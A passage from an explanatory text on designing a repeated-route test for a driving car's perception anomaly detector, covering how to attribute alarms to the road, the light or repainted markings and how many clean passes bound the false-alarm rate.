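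But the repetition helps to identify the cause of an alarm. If the vehicle drives different roads on different days, a researcher can't tell whether the detector reacted to the light, the street or the traffic. On a repeated route, an alarm at the same junction on every pass probably comes from the junction itself, while one that occurs there only on clear winter afternoons probably comes from the sun. If an alarm begins the day workers repaint the markings and continues in all weather, the paint is the likely cause.

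A suitable test would fit the detector and set its threshold on the first few months, then leave both unchanged for the remaining passes. The researcher would count the alarm events on each pass and check at each one whether the perception network still found the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Labels for lanes and signs could be reused until the road changed, but people would have to label pedestrians and cars on every pass. If each pass counts as one drive, 60 later passes without a false alarm would show that no more than about 5% of such passes have one. To isolate the effect of fresh paint, the researcher could compare passes in similar light from just before and just after the repainting.
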